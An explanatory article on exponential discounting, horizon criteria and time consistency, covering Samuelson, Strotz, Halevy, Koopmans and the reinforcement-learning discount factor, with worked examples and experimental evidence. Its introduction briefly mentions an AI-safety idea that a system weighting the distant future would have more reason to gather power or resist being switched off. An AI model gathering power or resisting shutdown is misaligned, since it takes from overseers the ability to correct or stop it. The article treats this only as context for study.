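# Exponential discounting and horizon criteria, from Samuelson and Koopmans to the reinforcement-learning discount factor

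## What do discount factors and horizons do to a stream of rewards?

Exponential discounting is a rule for adding up payoffs that arrive at different times. It multiplies a payoff's weight by the same number, the discount factor γ, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a payoff one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a payoff two steps away for 81%. The weights keep shrinking but never reach zero. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the rule for utility in 1937, and Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms about preference in 1960. The rule is also standard in dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in stages. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually have to choose γ before training starts.

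Instead of discounting, a decision maker can stop counting rewards at a fixed date, or ignore delay and judge by the long-run average reward. The choice of criterion often changes which action is best. It also bears on an idea in AI safety, that a system which gives little weight to the distant future would have less reason to gather power or resist being switched off.

### Streams, policies and decision processes

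A reward stream is a sequence of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂, …, one per time step, possibly without end. When the payoffs are goods that people consume, economists call the stream a consumption program, and they usually convert the goods into utility, a number for how well off the goods leave someone. Reward and utility play the same role in the formulas, but Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a reward is a known function that somebody specifies in advance, while economists have to infer utility from people's choices.

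Most streams depend on what the decision maker does along the way. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the process is in some state, the decision maker picks an action, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Nothing earlier matters once the current state is known. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. (Economists also use the word for taxes and interest-rate rules, which is a different thing.)

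In Rawat's example, a maintenance manager observes each period whether a bus engine has low or high mileage, then keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine has a 50% chance of being at high mileage the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and it stays at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and returns the engine to low mileage. A manager who counts only the current period never replaces the engine, since earning 0.2 beats losing 0.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is to replace the engine when it reaches high mileage. Starting from a high-mileage engine, this policy has a discounted value of 4.31, compared with 2 for keeping that engine forever.

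### Four ways of scoring a stream

Option A pays 10 now, at step 0, and nothing afterwards. Option B pays nothing until step 5, then 1 per step forever. The table gives the four common scores for both options. When payoffs are random, each score applies to expected payoffs.

| Criterion | Score of a stream | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon total, h steps | r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁ | 10 | h − 5 (zero if h is below 5) |
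| Undiscounted infinite total | r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | 10 | infinite |
| Discounted total | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | 10 | γ⁵/(1−γ) |
| Long-run average | limit of (r₀ + … + rₕ₋₁)/h as h grows | 0 | 1 |

B's discounted score is γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + …, or γ⁵S, where S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. The terms of S after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). B's score is therefore γ⁵/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, B is worth 0.59/0.1, or about 5.9, and A is the better choice. At γ = 0.99, the same stream is worth about 95, far more than A.

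Under the finite-horizon total, A wins by 10 to 5 over 10 steps, and B wins by 15 to 10 over 20 steps. This criterion suits a decision maker with a real deadline, but the best action then depends on how much time remains. With two periods left, replacing the worn bus engine yields −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, against 0.4 for keeping it. With one period left, keeping it is better. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a variant called receding-horizon control, in which the decision maker always looks h steps ahead, so the deadline never gets nearer.

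The undiscounted infinite total ranks B above A, which seems reasonable, but it cannot rank two streams whose totals are both infinite. A stream that pays 2 per step forever has an infinite total, and so does B. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, decline to compare infinite values. The long-run average does rank the two streams, since 2 is greater than B's average of 1, but it ignores any finite stretch of payoffs. If A paid ten million now and nothing afterwards, its long-run average would still be zero.

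Discounting keeps both early and late payoffs in the sum. It also keeps the sum finite, because if no payoff exceeds r_max, the total cannot exceed r_max/(1−γ). Shrinking the later terms also makes the standard algorithms for solving MDPs converge.

Kaelbling and colleagues built an example in which a different action is best under each of three criteria. The first action leads to a reward of 2 per step after two steps with no reward, the second to 10 per step after five, and the third to 11 per step after six. Over a five-step horizon the first action is best, with a total of 6 against zero for the others. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average. The second and third are nearly tied at γ = 0.9 because the third offers 10% more forever in exchange for one more step of waiting, which is worthwhile only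 when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At γ = 0.2, the first action has the highest discounted total, even though it has the lowest long-run average.

### Effective horizon and half-life

The effective horizon and the half-life both describe how quickly γ discounts future payoffs. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights, so a payoff of 1 per step forever has the same discounted value as 1 per step for 1/(1−γ) steps with no discounting. The half-life, log(½)/log(γ), is the number of steps after which a payoff's weight has fallen to one half. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the effective horizon through the half-life and treat the two as proportional. This is very nearly right when γ is close to 1, where the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

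| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Share of total weight beyond the effective horizon | Steps until under 1% of the weight remains | Value of option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 35% | 44 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% | 459 | 95 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 37% | 4,603 | 995 |

"Horizon" is a somewhat misleading word here, because payoffs past it still count. The share of total weight at step N or later is γᴺ, which is more than a third at the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, so option B makes only five payments inside it, worth 2.4 in all. Its payments from step 10 onward are worth 3.5, or 59% of its value. A single distant payoff can also decide a choice if it is big enough. For example, a payoff of 2,000 units at step 50, five effective horizons away, has a present value of 10.3 at γ = 0.9 and so beats option A.

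How far ahead a planner needs to look therefore depends on how large the payoffs can get. Under Dewanto and Gallagher's bound, everything from step τ onward is worth at most γ^τ·r_max/(1−γ) if no payoff exceeds r_max, so a planner who can tolerate an error of ε can solve for τ. For payoffs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is at most 10, and 44 steps bring the error below 0.1. Without a ceiling on payoffs, the bound gives no cut-off. If payoffs grow by 12% per step and γ = 0.9, each discounted payoff is slightly larger than the last (1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008), so the discounted total is infinite.

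How quickly a given γ discounts rewards over time also depends on how long a step lasts. OpenAI Five, a system trained to play the video game Dota 2, made 7.5 decisions per second. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward's weight from 46 seconds of game time to five minutes. The average match lasted 45 minutes, so even at the higher setting, a reward at the end of a match carried roughly a quarter of one percent of its full weight at the start.

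### What γ can stand for

Kaelbling and colleagues give three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, a probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick for keeping an infinite sum finite. Economists would first interpret it as a simple preference for having things sooner, which they call impatience or pure time preference.

On the interest reading, money available now can earn a return ρ per period, so one unit due in t periods is worth 1/(1+ρ)ᵗ today, and γ = 1/(1+ρ). Official rates tend to mix this reading with the others. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February 2026 for officials appraising UK public spending, set the rate at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, which gives a γ of about 0.966 and an effective horizon of about 30 years. The rate was the sum of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk, and 2% because people will probably be richer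 later and so gain less from an extra pound. Only the 0.5% for impatience is a taste. The 2% is a claim about how money converts into utility, so the guidance left it out for health benefits and discounted them at 1.5%.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. They compared the two main ways of estimating the risk-free rate. A formula based on social welfare gave 1.875%, and yields on inflation-linked government bonds pointed to slightly over 2%. The two methods need not agree, and Freeman and Groom note that the official rate and bond yields had been far apart in recent years. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026).

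Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish problems where γ describes something real, such as an interest rate or a risk of failure, from problems where somebody adds it to make the method work. They call the second kind artificial discounting. The formula is the same in both cases, so the distinction is easy to lose, but an artificial γ doesn't describe what anyone wants.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

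The discount factor γ can be read as the probability of surviving each step. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the process ends after each step with probability 1−γ, regardless of what has happened so far. Starting at step 0, the process reaches step k with probability γᵏ. The reward r_k arrives only if the process reaches step k, so it adds γᵏr_k to the expected total. Summing over all k gives exactly the discounted total.

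At γ = 0.9, the process in option B survives to step 5 with probability 0.59. If it does, it makes 10 payments on average from there, so B's expected total is 5.9. The effective horizon is the average lifetime of the process in steps, and the half-life is roughly the median lifetime.

Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, use this reading to choose γ for industrial equipment. If a plant's controller acts once an hour and the plant has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps, then γ^175,200 = 0.7, so γ ≈ 0.999998. The implied average lifetime is about 56 years. A much lower γ for such a plant would need a justification other than the risk of breakdown.

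Discounting and random stopping are equivalent only in their expected totals. Discounted at 0.9, B is worth 5.9 with certainty. Under random stopping, it yields no reward in 41% of runs, which matters to anyone who dislikes risk. The two can also differ outside standard MDPs. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) finds that they take different forms in its model of random walks over a network.

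The argument also holds only if the chance of stopping is known. Suppose it is either 1% or 20% per step, with even odds. The first step of delay then multiplies a payoff's weight by 0.895, but by step 50 the multiplier has risen to 0.99, because a process that has lasted that long almost certainly has the 1% rate. No single γ fits those weights. For one common distribution of belief over the possible rates, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives weights of the form 1/(1 + t/β)^α, where α and β describe the belief. This is hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall quickly at first and slowly later. HM Treasury also gave uncertainty as the reason for letting its discount rate decline to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75.

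A more serious failure occurs when the chance of ending depends on what the decision maker does. For example, a machine might earn 1.5 per step on a hard setting and break for good with probability 0.2 after each step. On a gentle setting, it might earn 1 per step and break with probability 0.05. Its expected lifetime earnings are 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 on the hard setting and 1/0.05 = 20 on the gentle one. An engineer who assumes a flat 10% risk and sets γ = 0.9 will value the hard setting at 15 and the gentle one at 10, and so run the machine hard. A model with one fixed γ cannot represent the benefit of making the machine last longer through care or maintenance.

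If the risk of ending varies only with the state, a separate discount factor for each state is enough. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) traces this state-dependent discounting to Lloyd Shapley, whose stopping games end with a probability that depends on the current position. If the risk varies with the action, the modeller can add a final state that pays nothing and give each action its own probability of leading there. Any γ still applied after that must represent something other than this risk.

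## Why did Samuelson discount utility exponentially, and when does a discounted plan stay consistent?

Before 1937, economists explained saving with a list of motives and had no single number to summarize them. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject to the Scottish economist John Rae, who asked in 1834 why some nations were richer than others. Part of Rae's answer was that people differ in how strongly they want to accumulate wealth. Concern for heirs and self-restraint strengthen this desire, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of an immediate pleasure weaken it. As an example of the effect of uncertainty, Rae pointed to sailors and soldiers, who spent freely because their lives were dangerous.

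The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added in 1889 that people underestimate their future wants because they picture them only dimly. He also treated saving as dividing goods among dates, much as a household divides its money between housing and food. In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher drew this division as a diagram, with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. It showed that people may want to consume now because they expect to be richer later, not only because they are impatient. Fisher still discussed Rae's motives at length and added others, including fashion.

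Samuelson's model replaced all these motives with one discount rate. He needed that rate to measure utility.

### Measuring utility from spending

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson's real aim in *A Note on Measurement of Utility* was to measure utility, and that his theory of discounting came out of this almost incidentally.

A shopper's choices show which of two baskets the shopper prefers, but not by how much. If one set of utility numbers fits the choices, so does any other set that keeps the same order. Samuelson wanted a cardinal measure of utility, in which only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. With such a measure, it makes sense to ask whether going from £10 to £20 a day adds more utility than going from £20 to £30.

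He imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a set period, while prices and tastes stayed the same, and watching how the person spread it out. He made four assumptions:

- Spending at a rate x gives utility U(x), and U is cardinal.
- The person multiplies utility at time t by e^(−πt). Here π is the discount rate, not the circle constant, and the discount factor for one unit of time is γ = e^(−π).
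- The value of a spending plan is the sum of these discounted utilities over the whole period, ∫U(x)e^(−πt)dt.
- The person makes this sum as large as the budget allows. Unspent money earns interest at a rate r, so the budget is S = ∫x·e^(−rt)dt, where S is the initial sum of money.

Because money earns interest until it leaves the account, spending one more pound at time t uses up only e^(−rt) pounds of the initial sum. It adds U′(x)e^(−πt) to the value of the plan, where U′(x) is marginal utility, the utility of an extra pound to someone already spending x. On the best plan, each pound of the initial sum must add the same amount at every date, or the person could gain by moving money from one date to another. If λ is that common amount, then U′(x)e^(−πt) = λe^(−rt), which gives

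U′(x) = λe^((π−r)t).

An observer can see how much the person spends at each time. As long as spending keeps rising or keeps falling, each level of spending occurs at only one date, so the formula gives the marginal utility at that level. Adding up the marginal utilities recovers U. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, the discount rate is 2%, and spending grows by 3% a year. Marginal utility falls by 3% a year, in inverse proportion to spending, so U is the logarithm of spending. If spending grew by only 1.5% a year, marginal utility would be inversely proportional to the square of spending, so doubling the person's spending would make an extra pound worth a quarter as much.

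The observer needs to know π first. Samuelson suggested varying the interest rate r until the person spent the same amount at every date. Interest then offsets impatience, so π equals r.

Samuelson chose a constant discount rate for simplicity and only "in the first instance", but Fievet notes that he never went on to consider an alternative. He needed to restrict the discount weights somehow, because if they could take any shape, an observer could explain the same spending with almost any utility function by choosing weights to match.

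Samuelson had little faith in the model as an account of behaviour. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a sum of this kind. One problem was that the model made satisfaction at each moment depend only on consumption at that moment. As he wrote in 1952, the wine someone drank yesterday can affect today's choice between wine and milk. He also denied that his measure had any connection with welfare.

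Economists adopted the model almost immediately anyway, to describe behaviour and to judge public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and resemblance to the compound interest formula. Koopmans later added to its standing by deriving it from axioms.

### Plans that survive reconsideration

Near the end of the article, Samuelson found that a person who stops partway through and plans again, discounting from the new present, would make the same decisions. At time τ, the weight on a later time t is e^(−π(t−τ)), which equals e^(πτ) × e^(−πt). Every remaining weight has grown by the same factor, e^(πτ), so the best way to spend the remaining money has not changed. A plan is time-consistent if it is best when made and still best when the time comes to carry it out.

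Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which other discount weights keep a plan consistent. A person might value champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, a reason that stays the same as the date approaches. But if they give it little weight because September is far away, that weight will change as September gets closer. Strotz put calendar reasons into the utility function and let the discount weight depend only on distance from the present. He then showed that plans stay consistent only if the weights are exponential.

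A plan can become inconsistent when discounting isn't exponential. Suppose a payoff t days away has a weight of 1/(1+t), a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, and someone with these weights must choose between 100 on day 10 and 120 on day 11. The table compares the two payoffs as valued on different days, first with hyperbolic weights and then with exponential weights at γ = 0.9.

| Viewed from | 100 on day 10, hyperbolic | 120 on day 11, hyperbolic | 100 on day 10, exponential | 120 on day 11, exponential |
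|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.1 | 10 | 34.9 | 37.7 |
| Day 6 | 20 | 20 | 65.6 | 70.9 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 108 |

With hyperbolic weights, the person plans to wait for the 120, is indifferent on day 6, and takes the 100 on day 10, even though the offer hasn't changed and the person has learned nothing new. With exponential weights, the 120 is always worth 1.08 times as much as the 100, so the person sticks with the plan to wait. A less patient person, with γ below 5/6, would choose the 100 from the start and stick with that.

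Strotz's proof is short when time moves in daily steps. Let w(n) be the weight of a payoff n days away. On day 0, a payoff on day n+1 counts w(n+1)/w(n) times as much as the same payoff on day n. On day n, the ratio is w(1)/w(0). If the two ratios differ, there is some pair of payoffs that the person ranks one way on day 0 and the other way on day n. For the plan to stay consistent, the ratios must therefore be equal for every n, so the weight shrinks by the same factor γ each day. If w(0) = 1, then w(n) = γⁿ.

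Strotz thought most people start out with weights that fall steeply at first and then level off, and that upbringing teaches many of them to plan consistently. People who never notice their inconsistency keep abandoning their plans, and he called them spendthrifts. Others bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he told his crew to tie him to the mast. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. But a binding commitment can leave people worse off if circumstances change, and he thought this was why they don't make more of them. Someone who cannot commit can still choose the best of the plans that their later self will follow.

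It is unclear which self should have the final say. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and doubted that the ethical questions had answers. The problem is also wider than discounting. Shefrin (2025) includes people who decide in advance which risks to accept and then change their minds as events unfold.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

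Fievet repeats a common summary of this result, that exponential discounting is necessary and sufficient for time consistency. This is true only if the weights depend solely on distance from the present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, makes this condition explicit by separating three properties.

Suppose that on day 0 someone chooses between 100 now and 120 a day later, and also between 100 on day 10 and 120 on day 11. On day 10, the person reconsiders the second choice.

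- Stationarity means that the two choices on day 0 come out the same way. Delaying both payments by ten days makes no difference.
- Time invariance means that the choice between 100 at once and 120 a day later comes out the same way on day 0 and on day 10.
- Time consistency means that the choice between 100 on day 10 and 120 on day 11 comes out the same way on day 0 and on day 10.

If any two of these properties hold, all three choices agree, so the third holds too. Halevy proves this for dated payments in general. The next table shows what four people with different weights would choose.

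| Weights | Day 0: 100 at once or 120 a day later | Day 0: 100 on day 10 or 120 on day 11 | Day 10: 100 at once or 120 a day later | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 throughout | 120 | 120 | 120 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, counting from the present | 100 | 120 | 100 | Time invariance only |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 on day 0 and 0.8 on day 10 | 120 | 120 | 100 | Stationarity only |
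| Hyperbolic, always counting from day 0 | 100 | 120 | 120 | Time consistency only |

Exponential discounting therefore doesn't guarantee consistency. Someone whose discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.8 discounts exponentially on both days but still abandons the plan. Frederick and colleagues make the same point about a discount rate that changes between periods.

Exponential discounting is not necessary for consistency either. Someone who always counts from day 0 gives day 10 a weight of 1/11 and day 11 a weight of 1/12. They still use those weights when day 10 arrives, so they still prefer to wait for the 120. This person gets more patient over time: they need twice as much to wait one day on day 0, but only 9.1% more on day 10.

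Reasons tied to a particular date work the same way. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of a preference about wine on day 10. This preference violates stationarity, but the person and their later self agree about whether to have wine that day. The post concludes that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

Millner and Heal (2018), who extend Halevy's three properties to infinite consumption streams, found that several papers define time consistency as stationarity combined with time invariance. Those two properties together imply time consistency, but preferences can be time consistent without having both.

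### Which discount weights are consistent?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a condition that covers all these cases. They consider an agent, meaning a decision maker that acts step by step, whose weights may change as it gets older. Let d(k,t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a payoff at time t. The agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

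d(k,t) = α(k) × d(1,t) for every t from k onward.

A plan stays consistent only if the later weights are a rescaled copy of what remains of the original ones. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so the agent never has a reason to change its plan. If the weights are not a rescaled copy, the ratio between some pair of dates has changed, and the agent can reverse its choice between payoffs on those dates. For example, suppose the weight of one day relative to the day before falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If the later payoff is between 1.11 and 1.25 times the earlier one, as in the offer of 120 against 100, the agent first plans to wait and then takes the earlier payoff.

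Under this condition, an agent can discount consistently with any list of weights for calendar dates, as long as it keeps using the same list. Strotz found that if the weights must also depend only on distance from the present, they have to be exponential.

One such list gives date t a weight of 1/(1+t)². On day 0, all the weights add up to 1.6 times the weight of that day's payoff. The remaining weights add up to 11.5 times the current day's weight on day 10, and 101.5 times on day 100. By this measure, the agent's effective horizon grows with its age, although it never changes its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a follow-up that tests different discount functions in a simulated agent, recommends a non-exponential function with both features.

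A fixed deadline satisfies the condition, because every payoff before the deadline keeps its full weight until the agent reaches it. A horizon that moves forward with the agent, as in the receding-horizon control that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, does not satisfy it. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, and the agent counts only the current step and the next one. At step 1 it passes up 1/2 because it plans to take 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it passes up 2/3 to wait for 3/4, and it continues this way forever, never collecting the reward. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 waits until step 3 and takes 3/4, because the 4/5 available a step later is worth only 0.72 to it.

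An agent that knows it is inconsistent can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. The agent with the two-step horizon might expect its later selves to take the reward at every even-numbered step. At step 2 it then takes the 2/3, since waiting would mean no reward until step 4, which is beyond its horizon. At step 1 it waits, because it knows it will take the 2/3 at step 2. But a policy of taking the reward at odd-numbered steps is just as stable, and yields only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter take this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

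Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper limit on how much the agent loses, judged by its original weights, and this limit shrinks as the changes in the weights get smaller. Rounding errors in an exponential discount factor are therefore not a concern, and neither is ignoring payoffs after a certain number of steps, provided the discounted payoffs beyond that point hardly matter. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead and that this seldom seems to make them play worse, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

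### Do people discount exponentially?

In experiments, people seem to apply much higher discount rates to short delays than to long ones. Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, whereas exponential discounting of the money would give the same rate for every delay. Many people also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Pigeons show similar reversals.

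A common model of this gives an immediate payoff full weight and a payoff k days away a weight of βγᵏ, where β is below 1. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, a payoff tomorrow counts for 69% as much as one today, while a payoff on day 11 counts for 99% as much as one on day 10. Someone with these weights takes 100 today over 120 tomorrow but plans to wait for the 120 when both payments are ten days further off. Economists have used this formula to explain why some people build up retirement savings while carrying expensive credit-card debt. People who know they will be tempted can lock their money away.

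Some people seem to know that they may not keep to their plans. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let a class of executives at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. The students could have made all three due at the end of term, but many chose earlier dates.

The evidence that discount rates keep falling is weaker than Thaler's figures suggest. Frederick and colleagues plotted estimates from many studies and found that the decline disappeared once they left out studies with horizons of a year or less. Measured discounting also depends on how experimenters divide up time. Daniel Read asked people about a delay of 24 months and about each of the three eight-month periods within it. The total discounting over the three periods was greater than the discounting over the full 24 months, and the rate was about the same in each period. No discount function,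 hyperbolic or exponential, can produce that gap.

In most of these experiments, subjects answered all the questions on the same day, so the results tested stationarity but could not show whether anyone would later abandon a plan. Halevy tested all three properties with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In week 1, the students stated how much they would need a week later to give up $100 immediately, and how much they would need in week 5 to give up $100 in week 4. In week 4, they chose again between $100 immediately and a payment a week later. Halevy then repeated the experiment with different payment rules and a five-week gap.

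| What a student's answers satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Repeat (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 41 | 22 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students were time consistent, or almost 60% if one-dollar differences are ignored. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had given stationary answers in the first week, so a same-day questionnaire would have missed their inconsistency. It would also have misclassified the 15 students who violated stationarity but kept to their plans. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting predicts choices that are time invariant but neither stationary nor time consistent. Only 12 students fitted that pattern, and just 3 of them were more impatient about immediate money, compared with 5 of 6 in the repeat experiment.

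Halevy suggests that some students at first doubted they would receive the later payments. If week 4 came and the money was there, they could keep to their original choice even though their preferences were not stationary. This resembles an unknown chance of stopping, where surviving the early steps makes further survival more likely. Other students may have been short of cash. On at least one of the two occasions, twenty-five students took the immediate $100 whatever the later payment was. Without them, the share of consistent students rises to 55%.

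Money may also be the wrong thing to test, since people can save or borrow it, and the theory concerns the utility they get from using it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found inconsistency when people scheduled unpleasant work but not when they scheduled payments. Halevy attributes the difference to the experiment's design, in which people made the first decisions about work in a laboratory and the later ones online.

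### Is there a single discount rate to measure?

Even when the delay is fixed, the estimated discount rate varies with the amount of money. Thaler's respondents treated $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, but $3,000 now as equal to $4,000 in a year. The continuously compounded annual rates are 139% and 29%. People also tend to discount losses less than gains, and many would rather pay a bill immediately than put it off.

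Later evidence also supports Samuelson's doubts about adding up utilities from separate moments. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to schedule a fancy French dinner over five weekends. When they would otherwise eat at home, 89% preferred the third weekend to the first. When the fifth weekend already included a lobster dinner, only 51% did. A sum of separate utilities cannot explain the change, because the lobster adds the same amount whichever weekend the French dinner falls on. Frederick and colleagues don't consider such choices mistakes, and they report that people usually don't either, even when someone points out the pattern.

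Several other influences can look like impatience. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate payment. When both payments had only a 50% chance of arriving, the share fell to 39%, which suggests that part of the appeal of immediate money is its certainty. Expected inflation and pay rises also make later money less valuable, even to someone who is not impatient.

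We cannot separate the discount rate from the utility function using only choices between single payments. If the formula U(x)γᵗ, with U positive, fits someone's choices, then so does its square, U(x)²γ^(2t), which ranks every option the same way but has a higher discount rate. Gretchen Chapman avoided this problem by measuring the utility of money separately, and found much lower discount rates for utility than for dollars.

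Estimates from everyday purchases vary just as widely. Consumers' appliance choices imply discount rates of 17–20% for air conditioners and 243% for electric water heaters, though some buyers may not have known how much energy each model would save. Frederick and colleagues find the evidence from the US military's downsizing in the 1990s more convincing, because the payments were large and the payer was reliable. More than 60,000 service members chose between a lump sum and yearly payments. The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below about 17.5%, and the interest rate was then 7%. More than half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

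## What did Koopmans prove about impatience?

Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, instead started from five postulates about how someone ranks endless consumption programs. None of them includes a preference for having things sooner, but together they imply impatience for broad classes of programs. With a stronger version of one postulate, they imply Samuelson's discounted sum.

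HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* traces the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Koopmans wanted a similar result for choices over time.

### The five postulates

In the table, x and y are programs, and (a, x) is the program that gives a in period 1 and then follows x, delayed by one period. U(x) is the utility of the whole program x, and is higher for better programs. Samuelson used U for utility at a single moment, but here lowercase u has that meaning.

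| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | If m < U(x) < M, there is a δ > 0 such that m < U(y) < M for every y within δ of x | A small enough change in every period causes only a small change in value |
| Sensitivity | U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x) for some a, b and x | What happens in period 1 can matter |
| Independence | If U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y). If U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y) | The ranking of present options does not depend on the future, and the ranking of futures does not depend on the present |
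| Stationarity | U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y) | Removing a common first period and moving the rest forward leaves the ranking unchanged |
| Best and worst programs | U(w) ≤ U(x) ≤ U(b) for some programs w and b and every x | There is a limit to how good or bad a program can be |

The distance between two programs is the largest difference between them in any one period. Koopmans's continuity postulate is slightly stronger than the version in the table, because one δ has to work for all programs exactly as good as x. In 1972 he restated the theory with postulates about preferences themselves, so he no longer had to assume a utility function at the start.

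Even the seemingly trivial sensitivity condition excludes the long-run average. Becker and Boyd (2002) point out in *Recursive Utility* that no change to a single period can affect an average over infinite time.

Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, illustrate stationarity with a job candidate who is indifferent between two universities. One pays 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and the other pays 5, 23 and 2. If a new law delays the academic year by a month and makes every university pay 7 in the meantime, stationarity implies that the candidate is still indifferent. The candidate makes both comparisons today, so stationarity alone doesn't guarantee time consistency.

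### From the postulates to a recursion

The postulates imply that the value of a program depends on only two numbers, one for the present and one for everything after it:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)).

Becker and Boyd prove this in two steps, using slightly different axioms.

1. Pick any continuation c and define u(a) = U(a, c). If u(a) = u(b), then a and b are equally good before c, and by independence they are equally good before every other continuation. Consumption in period 1 therefore affects the program's value only through u.
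2. If U(x) = U(y), then by stationarity U(a, x) = U(a, y). The continuation therefore affects the program's value only through its own value U.

The function V combines the two numbers and increases with both. Applying the formula again to the continuation gives V(u(x₁), V(u(x₂), U(x₃, …))), and so on. *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) gives the discounted sum as the special case in which V is u(x₁) + γU(x₂, x₃, …).

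Some impatience follows even without that special case. Suppose a is better than b in period 1. Let P be the program a, b, a, b, … and let Q be b, a, b, a, …, so that P = (a, Q) and Q = (b, P). If Q were at least as good as P, then by stationarity (a, Q), which is P, would be at least as good as (a, P). But (a, P) is better than (b, P), which is Q, so P would be better than Q, a contradiction. So P is better than Q, which means that a person facing an endless alternation of good and bad periods prefers to start with a good one.

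### From the recursion to a discounted sum

The recursion still allows a person's impatience to depend on how much they consume. To get a fixed discount factor, Koopmans strengthened the independence condition. He required that if two programs differ only in periods 1 and 2, their ranking must stay the same whatever consumption they share from period 3 on.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a proof that starts with programs that become constant after some period T. By stationarity, what holds for periods 1 and 2 also holds for periods 2 and 3, periods 3 and 4, and so on. These pairs overlap, and a theorem by William Gorman extends the independence from overlapping groups to every group of periods. The value of a program is then a sum with a separate function for each period:

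f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_T(x_T) + a term for the constant remainder.

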